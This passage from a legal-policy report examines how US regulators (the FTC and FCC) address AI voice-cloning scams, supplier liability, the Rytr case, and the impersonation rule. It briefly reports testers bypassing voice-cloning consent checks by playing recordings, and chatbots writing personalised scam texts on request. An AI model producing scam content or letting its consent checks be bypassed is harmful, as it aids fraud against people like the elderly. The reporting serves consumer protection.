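For decades the FTC also pursued the makers of punchboards, which shops used to run illegal lotteries. A customer paid to push a slip of paper out of one of the board's holes, hoping to win a prize. The makers ran no lotteries themselves, but they sold boards designed for them. Other targets included suppliers of mislabelled art and the organisers of pyramid schemes, who wrote false sales material for their recruits to repeat.

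In *Waltham Watch Co. v. FTC*, decided by an appeals court in 1963, the clockmaker Waltham had licensed its famous trademark to another business, which used the name to pass off clocks that Waltham had not made. Licensing a trademark is ordinarily lawful and harmless, but Waltham was liable because it knew about the deception and did nothing to stop it.

The cases suggest three elements:

1. The business supplied someone else with a product, a service or a statement.
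2. That person's use of it would itself be deceptive under Section 5.
3. Either the thing supplied was deceptive in itself, or the supplier knew or had reason to know that the customer would use it to deceive.

The main dispute is over how the third element applies to tools with both honest and dishonest uses. It is easy to describe a punchboard as "effectively designed to deceive" or to break the law in some other way. A voice-cloning service used by both audiobook producers and scammers is a harder case. Atleson thought Section 5 could apply even when deception was not a tool's only purpose. Ferguson agreed that it could, but only if the supplier had the necessary knowledge.

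The FTC might start with the Winsted case if it pursued the company that cloned Daniel's voice. The caller knew the voice was fake, just as the shops knew the labels were false, and in 1922 the shops' knowledge was no defence for the manufacturer. But a cloned voice, unlike a false label, misleads people only when somebody passes it off as real, so the FTC would probably need to prove knowledge. A company with many thousands of customers can be fairly sure that some are scammers without knowing which, and it is unclear whether that general awareness counts as "reason to know". The older cases don't settle this because they involved a known licensee or a product with essentially one use.

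Ferguson also finds the doctrine inconsistent. Courts sometimes treat the supplier as breaking the law directly and sometimes as helping someone else break it. If the violation is direct, it seems natural to require a false statement by the supplier, and a cloning company tells Ruth nothing. If the supplier is a helper, the law usually requires that it know what it is helping with. Both readings make the FTC's task harder when the tool is general-purpose.

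### Khan's case that existing law was enough

On 25 April 2023 the FTC made a broader argument in a joint statement with the CFPB, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the laws against job discrimination. The agencies said that their existing powers covered automated systems. The statement mostly concerned discrimination, for instance by software that screens job applicants or borrowers, and added little on fraud.

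FTC Chair Lina Khan said that day that there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". In a *New York Times* article the following week, she warned that generative AI could make fraud easier, and said the FTC would look at the companies whose tools enabled scammers as well as the scammers themselves.

Khan's general point was sound, since the laws against wire fraud and deception cover Ruth's call without mentioning AI. Her claim about toolmakers was less certain, and the FTC did not test it in 2023. *Comment of the Federal Trade Commission* (2024), a submission to the agency that regulates telephone calls, lists the FTC's recent AI cases. The FTC had sued WealthPress and Automators AI over investment schemes that advertised their use of AI, Amazon over its handling of children's voice recordings, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers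 as shoplifters. It accused each company of its own misconduct, so it did not have to show that a toolmaker was responsible for its customers' fraud.

### A prize for stopping voice clones

On 16 November 2023 the FTC announced the Voice Cloning Challenge, a competition for ways to protect people from cloned voices. Entries could try to prevent unauthorised cloning, detect clones during a call, or identify them afterwards. Half the score depended on how well an idea would work and how easily someone could put it into practice, 30% on how well it would hold up as the technology changed, and 20% on whether it placed responsibility on companies and kept the burden on consumers low.

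The FTC accepted entries for eleven days in January 2024 and announced four winners on 8 April. Three of them shared $35,000. The fourth, Pindrop Security, could receive only recognition because it was a large organisation.

| Winner | Approach | What it would have needed to help Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| AI Detect, from OmniSpeech | AI that looks for subtle differences between real and synthetic voices | The detector working on her phone or network during the call |
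| DeFake, from Ning Zhang of Washington University in St. Louis | Inaudible distortions added to a recording to make it harder to clone | Daniel's video to have carried the distortions before he posted it |
| OriginStory | Sensors that confirm a human is speaking, with a watermark added to the audio | Devices that create and check the watermark, and Ruth's distrust of any call without one |
| Pindrop Security | Detection that examines audio in two-second chunks | The detector working on her phone or network during the call |

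The judges assessed written descriptions and optional videos, so an award did not show that a product worked at scale. DeFake also can't protect recordings that were posted online without it. The FTC concluded that there was "no single solution", and a $35,000 prize was unlikely to produce one. The entries also differ in how much they depend on other parties. Ruth could use a detector on her phone without any help from Daniel, but OriginStory depends on device makers adopting a common system.

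### How easily can a scammer use the products?

In March 2025 Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, examined whether voice-cloning companies were taking the kind of precautions Atleson had asked for. Its report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, found that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. The testers used existing recordings of an employee, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025).

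| Company | What the user had to do | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify | Tick a box, or make a similar declaration, to confirm a right to clone the voice | The user can lie |
| Resemble AI | Record the voice live | The testers played a recording from a computer |
| Descript | Read and record a statement of consent | Consumer Reports considered it easy to bypass |

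NBC Miami describes how the testers got past Resemble AI's check. A tick-box is close to the mere warning that Atleson had called inadequate, since it is only a notice of what users are supposed to have. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the study was small, relied partly on the companies' self-reports, and did not get answers from all of them. The study also doesn't measure how many scammers use these six products, but one successful attempt is enough to show that a check can fail.

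Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me* reports that one of the companies pointed to its other safeguards, including a block on the voices of hundreds of public figures. The block may help against political deepfakes and fake celebrity endorsements, but it doesn't protect Daniel, because he isn't a public figure.

In the Consumer Federation of America's less systematic 2025 test, Winters got a chatbot to write a hundred personalised scam texts with little effort. One series of requests can't show how often chatbots refuse. For refusal rates, Winters cites a 2024 benchmark by Stanford researchers, in which chatbots complied with most plainly harmful requests. Refusals varied with the model and the wording, and both tests predate today's chatbots.

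In July 2026, the same group asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate Speechify, one of the six companies in the earlier study. For Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), UCLA law students opened free and paid accounts and cloned the voices of a private individual and Joe Biden. Speechify needs 5 to 60 seconds of audio to clone a voice, and its cheapest plan with cloning costs $19 a month, billed annually.

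The students then supplied scripts from familiar scams. In one, a boss asked for five $100 gift cards. In another, a frightened grandchild under arrest needed $5,000 for bail and begged Grandma not to tell Mom and Dad. Speechify produced the audio without a warning or a refusal. It also made the cloned Biden voice repeat a message from a real robocall that discouraged voting in New Hampshire's 2024 primary.

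Speechify asked users to read a set script aloud, apparently to show that the speaker was present and willing, but when the students played a recording with different words, the system accepted it. The company told customers on its website that they could "clone anyone's voice in seconds".

The Consumer Federation of America makes two main arguments under Section 5. It argues first that selling the service without real checks is unfair, because victims cannot protect themselves and better checks would cost little. It also argues that the tick-box and the script mislead people into thinking that Speechify prevents unauthorised cloning. This second argument is attractive because it concerns the company's own statements and so doesn't depend on the means and instrumentalities doctrine. However, the people most at risk, such as Ruth, never see those statements and so don't rely on them when they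 answer the phone.

### Rytr and the limits of the doctrine

The FTC used the doctrine against an AI company, Rytr, in September 2024. Rytr sold a writing assistant that could produce 43 kinds of text, including emails, song lyrics and job descriptions. One option generated customer reviews. A user entered a few keywords, chose a tone and received up to three drafts. For $29 a month, subscribers could generate unlimited text.

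The FTC said that Rytr's drafts often contained specific details the user had not supplied, so the reviews would almost certainly be false if posted. According to Federal Register (2024), which contains the agency's summary and the dissents, 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 drafts. In another count, 114 subscribers had each generated more than 1,000, and 630 more than 100. The FTC accused Rytr of supplying the means to deceive and of acting unfairly by offering a service that could generate unlimited false reviews. Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering any service for writing reviews or testimonials, under an order that was to last 20 years.

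Lekas, writing for a software industry association, notes that the commissioners approved the case by three votes to two. Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* argues that the case was new more for its theory of liability than for its connection with AI, because the FTC was holding a company directly liable for what its customers might do.

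The two dissenters, Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, pointed out that the complaint did not identify any Rytr review that anyone had posted. Holyoak added that an honest customer could use a draft as a starting point and correct it. For example, a draft about dog shampoo that mentioned shedding might remind the owner that the dog had been shedding more. She also argued that Rytr had made no false statement itself, since its users chose the product and tone and decided whether to publish.

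The FTC's best evidence was that the 24 heaviest users had generated at least 240,000 drafts between them. That is an average of at least 10,000 each, more products than anyone could have honest opinions about. Holyoak replied that the complaint did not give the period involved. That criticism is fair, but even over several years such numbers should have made Rytr suspicious. They were not a reason to take the feature away from honest users too. A limit on reviews per account would have dealt with the heaviest users with much less harm.

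The FTC cancelled the order on 22 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). Ferguson was chairman by then, and Rytr consented to the cancellation. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump had told the agency to review past orders that might burden AI innovation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the cancellation as the first FTC action to carry out the plan.

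The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* said the complaint had never described a violation of Section 5. It accepted that the doctrine can still apply when a business supplies deceptive marketing material, sells an inherently deceptive product, or knows or has reason to know that a customer will use its product to break the law. But it said that a product with a legitimate use that helps consumers is not inherently deceptive. Little of Atleson's broader wording therefore still applies, at least under the present FTC.

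Because the position puts so much weight on what a company knows, it could reward companies for not looking. According to the Speechify complaint, the company's privacy policy says employees do not monitor what users create. A company that never looks at its customers' scripts will rarely learn that one of them is scamming grandmothers. The words "reason to know" are meant to address this, but they will work only if the FTC accepts obvious warning signs as reason to know.

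### Would liability chill lawful tools and speech?

Ferguson's broader objection was that the theory against Rytr had no natural limit, since people can also use pencils, printers, billboards and word processors to deceive. The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in copyright law when film companies sued Sony over its Betamax video recorder. In 1984 it refused to hold Sony liable merely for selling a machine that had substantial lawful uses, but in 2005 it allowed liability in *Grokster*, where the makers of file-sharing software had set out to promote infringement. Ferguson wanted a comparable line under Section 5 between a company that happens to sell a product that a fraudster can use and one that knowingly takes part in the fraud.

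He also argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict both speech and the tools people use to speak. If Rytr was liable because someone might use it to write a fake review, Microsoft could be liable for Word. A reader had made much the same complaint in a comment on Atleson's post in March 2023, a week after it appeared. Holyoak was particularly worried about settlements, because other companies read them and may remove useful features to stay out of trouble, even though no court has approved the legal theory behind them.

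Defenders of liability can answer that a cloning service has much more control over how its product is used than a pencil maker does, or than Sony had over a recorder it had sold. The service produces the voice that deceives the victim, usually on its own computers, where it can examine a request or close an account.

There is also some precedent in the FTC's case against Neovi, which the Ninth Circuit upheld in 2010. Neovi's website let customers create and send cheques without properly verifying that they controlled the bank accounts. The site had honest customers, and fraudsters entered the stolen account details. The court still found Neovi's own conduct unfair, because the company had created and delivered the cheques and the harm was foreseeable. The case is a closer comparison to voice cloning than a pencil is, though Neovi had received many complaints of fraud, so the ruling doesn't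 establish that a company is liable the first time someone misuses its product.

The burden on lawful users depends on what companies must do. The Consumer Federation of America proposes live confirmation from the person whose voice is being cloned, or approval from that person's own account. Most narrators could do this in a few minutes. Someone who has already lost their speech to illness could not read a script aloud, and would need another way to prove consent before making a clone from old recordings.

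Screening the text is more intrusive than checking consent, because the company would have to examine private messages. A filter that blocked a fake plea for bail from a grandchild might also block a novelist's dialogue or a bank's training video. The case for checking consent is therefore stronger. Neither measure would stop a capable criminal from running a cloning model on his own computer, but each could make fraud harder for the many who would rather use a cheap website.

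### The FTC's 2026 proposal on AI accuracy

The FTC's latest proposal on how Section 5 applies to AI has little to do with scams. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 to replace differing state laws on AI with a single national policy. According to McDonald Hopkins' *The FTC wants your AI to tell the truth* (2026), the order directed the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies to AI models and to address state laws that require changes to their outputs. The FTC missed the March 2026 deadline and published a proposed policy statement on 1 July.

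The FTC proposed that an AI company may be deceiving customers who expect accurate answers if it secretly steers its model's answers towards ideological goals. It suggested that federal law could override state laws that require such steering, and gave Colorado's AI law as an example. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) points out that Colorado had already repealed and modified that law. Companies could avoid liability by clearly and repeatedly disclosing what their systems prioritise, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026).

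The proposal protects a company's customers, whereas Atleson was concerned with people like Ruth, whom those customers might deceive. Under the proposal, the deception lies in what the company leads its customers to expect, so the means and instrumentalities doctrine isn't needed. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* nevertheless describes the proposal as a significant extension of ordinary deception law, from false claims about a product to the design of the model.

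A chatbot's refusal to write a scam message seems unlikely to count as steering, since the FTC does not object to companies blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks, according to Spencer Fane (2026). Ordinary mistakes would not violate Section 5 either, though a company could still violate it by understating how often its model makes them.

Advocacy groups now raised the objections about speech and legal authority. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argued that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by letting the FTC decide which AI outputs are accurate enough. It also said the agency was exceeding its powers under Section 5 and could not use them to override state AI laws. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, agreed that the FTC had no power to override state laws and disputed that a company deceives anyone by obeying them.

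The two commissioners had voted unanimously to seek comments on the proposed statement, with a deadline of 31 July 2026. Unlike Atleson's post, a final version would carry the commissioners' authority, but it would still be guidance, and the FTC would have to prove a violation of Section 5 in each case.

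## The FTC rule against impersonation

Between 2021 and 2024, the FTC developed a binding rule that forbids posing as a government body or a business. The agency's blog posts and policy statements, by contrast, only explain how it reads Section 5. Section 5 already made such impersonation illegal, but the rule gave the FTC a quicker way to recover victims' money and a way to fine first offenders.

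### Refunds after *AMG Capital*

Until 2021 the FTC usually sought refunds under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a federal court for a "permanent injunction". For decades, courts read that provision as allowing them to order defendants to repay victims. One court ordered Scott Tucker, whose companies had misled short-term borrowers about the cost of their loans, to pay $1.27 billion. In April 2021, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 13(b) did not authorise the award. The Court reasoned that an injunction controls future conduct, and that Congress had dealt with refunds elsewhere in the Act, under conditions that would mean little if the FTC could bypass them.

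Those conditions are in Section 19, which offers two routes to a refund, as the FTC explained in the Federal Register (2024). When a defendant has violated Section 5 but no specific rule, the FTC must first win before its own administrative law judge and obtain a final decision from the commissioners, which the defendant can appeal. It must then open a new case in a federal district court and prove that the conduct was fraudulent or dishonest. When a defendant has violated a rule, the FTC can ask the district court for refunds directly.

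Someone who poses as a bank or the tax office will struggle to argue that they acted honestly, so the main drawback of the longer route is delay. The process can take years, and a scammer can move the money abroad in a day.

Breaking a rule also exposes a first offender to civil penalties, which in 2024 could reach $51,744 per violation. The FTC must show that the defendant knew the rule prohibited the conduct, or that the circumstances fairly imply such knowledge. Penalties may deter fraud, but they go to the Treasury rather than to victims.

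In July 2021, the House of Representatives passed a bill to reverse *AMG*, but the Senate did not pass it. The FTC could write a rule without waiting for Congress.

### From first notice to final rule

The FTC could not write a rule against impersonation quickly. The FTC Act requires the agency to publish an advance notice and then a detailed proposal, and to have evidence that the practice is widespread. Anyone interested may ask for a hearing, with cross-examination if important facts are in dispute.

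The FTC published its first notice on 23 December 2021 and received 164 comments, 140 of them from individual consumers. No commenter opposed the idea of a rule. In February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT's public release, one woman described a caller who had posed as her grandson and asked for bail money. She wrote that such callers "sound so true and reliable".

The proposal that followed on 17 October 2022 covered only the impersonation of governments and businesses. It drew 78 comments, and several asked the FTC to add individuals. AARP cited more than $500 million in reported losses to romance scams in 2021. EPIC argued that people deceived by someone posing as a lover or relative are especially unlikely to report the fraud.

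Businesses were more worried about another part of the proposal, which would have made it illegal to provide the means and instrumentalities for impersonation, even if the supplier didn't know what its customer was doing. At the hearing before the FTC's chief administrative law judge on 4 May 2023, several trade associations asked the agency to add a knowledge requirement. Another speaker, William MacLeod, said that "people unaware of a fraud should not face massive liability for it".

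The FTC set the supplier provision aside for more work and adopted the rest by a 3–0 vote in February 2024. The *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) appeared in the Federal Register on 1 March and took effect on 1 April, about 27 months after the first notice. Throughout 2023, therefore, the FTC still relied on Section 5 alone against most impostors.

### What the rule forbids

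The rule prohibits two things in commerce:

1. Materially and falsely posing as a government body, a business, or an officer of either.
2. Materially misrepresenting an affiliation with one of them, including its endorsement or sponsorship.

Either can happen "directly or by implication", so a letter with a fake government seal may break the rule even if the sender never claims in the text to be from the government. "Officer" includes employees and agents as well as executives. "Materially" means the lie is likely to affect someone's choices or conduct regarding goods or services.

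The caller who posed as Daniel to Ruth would not have broken the rule, even if it had been in force, because Daniel is neither a government body nor a business. The rule would have covered the fake lawyer if he claimed to work for a named law firm, since he would have been posing as an agent of a business, or if he had claimed to be a police officer, since he would have been posing as an officer of a government body. Many family-emergency scams include a character of this kind, so the rule covers more of them than its title suggests. It does not cover a call in which the scammer poses only as the grandson.

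The FTC later promoted the rule as a response to AI, describing impersonation in its 2024 regulatory plan as a fraud that generative AI can "turbocharge". But the two prohibitions apply whether or not the impersonator uses AI, and the FTC started work on them before cheap voice cloning became a public concern.

### The two additions proposed in 2024

On the day it published the final rule, the FTC proposed to extend it. A new section 461.4 would ban impersonating individuals, in much the same words as the existing bans. The proposal defined an individual as any person or party, "real or fictitious", that was neither a government nor a business. The FTC named the grandparent scam as one of the proposal's targets. The ban would include impersonation by implication, so it would cover a caller who said only "Grandma, it's me".

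The ban would probably have mattered more for romance scams, in which the scammer often invents the person he claims to be. Between 2019 and 2023, consumers reported losing about $4.98 billion in 307,370 romance scams. They reported losing about $339 million, or about one fifteenth as much, in 152,696 cases of impersonation of a friend or relative.

Section 461.5 again addressed suppliers and would prohibit them from providing goods or services "with knowledge or reason to know" that someone would use them for impersonation that broke the rule. The FTC's announcement, as quoted by the law firm Mintz (2024), gave the example of a firm "such as an AI platform that creates images, video, or text".

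Many organizations besides AI companies were possible targets. In comments on the first notice, Microsoft had said that scammers typically rely on payment processors, and Apple had pointed to the grey markets where scammers sell goods bought with stolen gift cards. A trademark law firm had listed landlords and the US Postal Service among the possible suppliers.

Ruth had more to gain from section 461.5 than from section 461.4 because the FTC could find the cloning company more easily than the caller. Some commenters on the 2022 proposal had made a similar argument about foreign scammers, who may be beyond the reach of American courts but still buy services from American companies.

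The FTC made only modest claims about how much either addition would deter impostors. It acknowledged research suggesting that harsher penalties influence people less than the perceived chance of being caught. That point applies strongly to an anonymous caller abroad and much less to a registered company, which knows the FTC can find it.

### The dispute over "reason to know"

Consumer groups supported both additions. EPIC's *APA Comments*, a joint filing with NCLC, the Consumer Federation of America and three other groups, argued that suppliers speed up scams and often act as gatekeepers. It said romance scams could hardly operate on their present scale if dating sites did not ignore them. The Consumer Federation of America (2024) made the same complaint about internet phone companies that carry obviously fraudulent robocalls. Liability would give suppliers a reason to look closely at customers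 whose fraud they profit from, which they otherwise have little reason to do.

The technology industry aimed most of its criticism at 461.5, the supplier provision. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in generative AI, and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) both supported the ban on impersonating individuals. But the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) said it could not support the ban unless the FTC also narrowed the supplier provision.

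The FTC said that its proposed section 461.5 "would not change the state of the law", because Section 5 of the FTC Act already prohibited supplying the means to deceive. It concluded that the amendments would impose no compliance costs. Andreessen Horowitz disputed both statements.

The FTC relied on earlier cases about suppliers who pass on a false or misleading claim "with knowledge or reason to expect" that it may deceive consumers. TechNet (2024), an association of technology executives, argued that the supplier must both pass on something false and actually know about the intended fraud. The wording of the test supports TechNet on the first point, because it requires a false or misleading claim, while 461.5 would have applied to any goods or services, even if the supplier's own statements were honest. It gives TechNet less support on the second, because "reason to expect" is a lower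 standard than actual knowledge.

The Abundance Institute, a pro-technology non-profit, added that the FTC's evidence included no supplier that had passed on a false representation. If that is right, the FTC showed that scammers use other companies' services, but not that suppliers commonly break the law as the older cases define it.

The claim that the provision would cost nothing is the hardest to defend. A company that may be liable for what it had reason to know will want to check its customers, which costs money. Consumer groups supported the provision partly because they wanted companies to make these checks. The costs might well have been worthwhile, but the FTC needed to estimate them.

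TechFreedom (2024), a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, warned that the proposal could cover Photoshop as well as generative AI. It preferred the test in the FTC's telemarketing rule, under which a company is liable if it knows, or deliberately avoids knowing, about the violation. TechFreedom wanted the test to require knowledge about the particular customer, and supported Andreessen Horowitz's proviso that suppliers need not conduct "prior due diligence" on their customers.

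Public Knowledge and EFF (2024), two groups that campaign for users' rights online, urged the FTC to interpret "reason to know" as actual knowledge or wilful ignorance of specific unlawful uses, but did not ask it to drop the provision. The practical difference is clearest for a cloning company that knows scammers sometimes use such services but never looks at its customers' scripts.

| Proposed test | Main supporters | Would the cloning company be liable? |
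|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge, plus a false claim or deceptive product of its own | TechNet; CTA's version was similar | No |
| Knowledge or deliberate avoidance of it, concerning a specific customer or use | TechFreedom, Public Knowledge and EFF | Only if it had a specific suspicion and chose not to check |
| Knowledge or reason to know | The FTC, EPIC and the other consumer groups | Possibly, if the signs of fraud were obvious enough |
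| No stated knowledge requirement, as in the 2022 draft | The American Bankers Association | Probably, on the draft's wording |

The approach favoured by Public Knowledge and EFF would protect an honest toolmaker from liability for a customer it had no reason to suspect, but it could also reward companies for not checking on their customers. The "reason to know" standard, however, leaves companies unsure how much checking is enough.

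The FTC could have reduced the uncertainty by listing precautions that would normally protect a supplier, such as confirming that a person has agreed before a customer clones their voice. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a think tank, recommended that the agency offer best practices. Without such guidance, cautious companies might drop lawful features while careless ones risked liability.

*FTC Sharpens Its AI Agenda With Novel Impersonation Rulemaking*, by lawyers at Latham & Watkins, predicted a dramatic increase in legal risk for generative AI companies. It said that section 461.5 of the proposed rule combined two "fringe aspects" of the FTC's powers, the means and instrumentalities doctrine and liability for what a company should have known. But the FTC Act's knowledge requirement for civil penalties would still have applied, so a company could not have been fined merely because one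 of its customers was a scammer.

TechFreedom argued that Section 230 shielded AI developers from liability for content their users create, unless the developers materially contributed to what made that content unlawful. The Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry group, also objected to holding generative AI companies liable when customers misuse their products.

An FTC rule can't override a statute, so these objections would succeed wherever Section 230 applies. But Section 230 probably doesn't protect a service that produces the deceptive voice, and it would give little protection to many other potential targets of the rule, such as a call centre or a firm that sells lists of likely victims. At most, the objections were a reason to exempt some online services.

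### What happened to the proposals

In a notice dated 26 December 2024, the FTC said it would not proceed with 461.5 "at this time". It gave no reason beyond "further consideration". By then, Donald Trump had won the presidential election and chosen Ferguson, who had dissented in the Rytr case, as the next FTC chairman. That may have influenced the decision, but there was also a procedural reason to drop the provision.

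Six organisations had asked for a hearing, and the only facts they disputed concerned suppliers. Without section 461.5, the FTC had no disputed facts to resolve and no need for cross-examination. It could invite nine organisations to speak for 15 minutes each and try to finish the less controversial ban on impersonating individuals.

The hearing took place on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. Truth in Advertising, a non-profit that had supported both additions, spoke at the hearing, according to its page *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments*. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote soon afterwards that it was hard to predict what Ferguson would do with the FTC's unfinished rules.

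Nearly two years later, the FTC appears to have neither adopted nor formally withdrawn the ban. The FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* of August 2026 lists the impersonation rule among current rulemakings, but this does not show that the agency intends to add individuals. The 2024 proposal would also have added "Individuals" to the rule's title, but the title still referred only to government and businesses when the FTC (2026) announced its next step that September. The rule therefore still does not cover posing as someone's grandson, although most of the proposal's critics did not object to banning it.

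The new leadership has kept using the existing rule. In 2025 the FTC invoked it against a debt-relief scheme that targeted older Americans and veterans, according to commentary on Mondaq, and a court temporarily halted the operation. The agency also relied on a 1999 financial privacy law that forbids tricking people into revealing their bank details. The FTC can also seek refunds and penalties under that law, which might apply to a call like Ruth's if the caller obtained access to her account.

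### The 2026 notice on advertising systems

On 24 September 2026 the FTC asked for comments on whether to amend the rule to address how online platforms promote impostors' advertisements. This was an advance notice, the earliest formal stage of rulemaking. The FTC did not propose specific changes and said it might take some other action instead, according to *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule to Address Platforms' Role* (2026).

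The notice concerns ad optimisation, in which a platform's software predicts which users are most likely to respond to an advertisement. It can also help a scammer find victims. If retired people click on a fake investment offer, the software may start showing it to more retired people.

The FTC complained that online ad platforms profit "regardless of whether the third parties are legitimate", according to MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026). Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads* reports that the FTC also said technology companies can "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk". Chris Mufarrige, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told WSB-TV that companies such as Google and Meta were not doing enough.

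Pressure had been building since November 2025, when Reuters reported that Meta had projected that about 10% of its revenue, or $16 billion a year, would come from advertisements for scams and illegal goods. Consumer Reports (2025) cited this finding in a letter to the FTC and state attorneys general. Meta called the estimate too broad. The figure also includes revenue from advertisements for illegal goods sold without impersonation, so it does not measure the fraud that the rule covers.

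Comments were due by 30 November, according to PRIA's *FTC Seeks Comments on Extending Mortgage Ad Info Rules*. EPIC asked the FTC to make platforms do four things:

- verify who is buying ad-optimisation services;
- refuse to sell those services to confirmed impersonators;
- give consumers certain information about advertisers;
- keep certain records of the advertisements they sell.

Truth in Advertising also urged the FTC to hold platforms accountable, as Targeted News Service reported.

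These requests raise much of the same argument as 461.5, but about advertising platforms instead of AI companies. Refusing confirmed impersonators is the easiest request to justify, since a platform that has confirmed the fraud has actual knowledge of it. Verifying every buyer is closer to the due diligence that Andreessen Horowitz wanted to rule out, but a verification requirement would at least make clear what platforms had to do, unlike the "reason to know" standard.

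Ferguson's FTC has been sceptical of supplier liability. It cancelled the Rytr order partly because the product had legitimate uses, and advertising systems have far more of them. But a platform is more closely connected to the fraud than a seller of writing software is, because the scammer pays the platform to deliver the message and the platform's software determines who sees it. The FTC might therefore argue that the platform's own conduct is unfair, without relying on the means and instrumentalities doctrine.

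Investment fraud accounts for most of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI, so a rule on advertising could affect a larger share of AI-enabled fraud than a ban on posing as relatives. The existing rule's gap for individuals would still matter. The rule covers a deepfake of a company's chief executive promoting a false investment in the company's name, because this impersonates an officer of a business. It might not cover a deepfake of a retired footballer unless the deepfake also falsely claimed a connection with a business or government body.

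The new proposal would not affect Ruth's caller, because he bought no advertisement. Even people who meet scammers through advertisements may have to wait a long time for help. If the FTC takes as long over this amendment as it did over the original rule, the amendment will take effect around the end of 2028.

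## Telephone rules and the anti-scam bills

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". Congress wrote it to deal with recorded sales calls, but its wording also fits many calls made with cloned voices. Unlike Section 5, it lets recipients of illegal calls sue the caller.

### Consent and damages

The Act, which appears in the U.S. Code under *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*, forbids calling a mobile phone with an autodialer or with an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the person called has consented or there is an emergency. An autodialer is a machine that generates numbers at random or in sequence and dials them. The ban also applies to callers abroad if they ring someone in the United States. A separate provision restricts artificial and prerecorded voices on home landlines, but the Federal Communications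 Commission (FCC), which enforces the Act, has long exempted many noncommercial calls to those lines.

Ruth's caller picked her because he had found Daniel's video, so he did not need an autodialer. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) concludes that such a targeted call is not legally a robocall. This seems inconsistent with the Act, which covers calls made with an autodialer *or* an artificial voice. If the caller played a recording of the cloned voice to Ruth's mobile phone, he broke the law even if he dialled by hand.

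Ruth could sue for her actual loss or $500 per violation, whichever is greater, and a court could triple the award if the caller acted knowingly or wilfully. If she could show that the illegal call caused her $9,000 loss, she could claim that amount and might receive up to $27,000. State attorneys general can also sue on behalf of residents for $500 or more per violation, according to the U.S. Code.

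These sums frighten legitimate companies, since 10,000 illegal calls could cost $5 million before any tripling, but they are unlikely to worry a scammer whom nobody can identify. The FCC can impose fines too, but it must ask the Department of Justice to collect them. The Congressional Research Service found that the government collected none of the robocall penalties imposed in 2023. Of nine cases the FCC had referred since January 2018, the department was actively pursuing two.

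### The FCC's inquiry and ruling

On 16 November 2023, the day the FTC announced its Voice Cloning Challenge, the FCC opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls. It said that voice cloning appeared to fall within the Act's existing restrictions and asked whether others agreed. It also asked how AI could help phone companies block illegal calls. The FCC's *CAC Final Report* (2024) quotes chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel as hoping for tools that would find fraud "before it ever reaches us at home".

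The attorneys general of 26 states replied that any AI technology that generates a human voice should count as an artificial voice, and no commenter opposed that reading. The FCC adopted it on 2 February 2024 and released the ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), six days later. Callers who use AI-generated voices therefore need consent unless an exemption applies, and they must say at the start of the message who is responsible for the call.

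The ruling interpreted the 1991 Act and created no new offence. It made little difference to recorded voice clones, because a recording is a "prerecorded voice" however it was made. It had more effect on AI systems that generate their replies during the conversation. A business might have argued that such a system was equivalent to a live agent and so needed no consent, but the FCC rejected that argument.

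The FCC also thought that the consent requirement would protect people who received illegal calls, because they would know to be cautious. That seems optimistic in a case like Ruth's, since she thought she was talking to Daniel and would be cautious only if she suspected the voice was artificial.

### When the scammer speaks live

A scammer can also use a voice converter, software that changes his speech into Daniel's voice almost immediately, so he can answer Ruth's questions in his own words. The Act is harder to apply here than to a recording because a person is speaking throughout the call.

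The FCC's ruling supports both sides. It says cloned voices are artificial "because a person is not speaking them", whereas a person does speak through a converter. However, it also covers technology that makes a real person appear to be speaking on the call, and it says a live agent's presence does not exempt a call from the Act. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) interprets this to include an agent who controls the artificial voice.

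The FCC based its point about live agents on an earlier ruling about soundboards, which let call-centre workers choose recorded clips to play. Those workers did not speak the words themselves, so the comparison with a converter is imperfect. In 2023, a federal appeals court had also described an artificial voice as including one "originated by artificial intelligence", but with a converter the scammer originates the speech and the software alters it.

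A later FCC proposal suggests that the agency thought the Act could cover live use. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), published that summer under nearly the same title as the ruling, would have exempted people with speech or hearing disabilities who use an artificial voice to talk on the phone. They would have little need for an exemption if the Act didn't cover live use.

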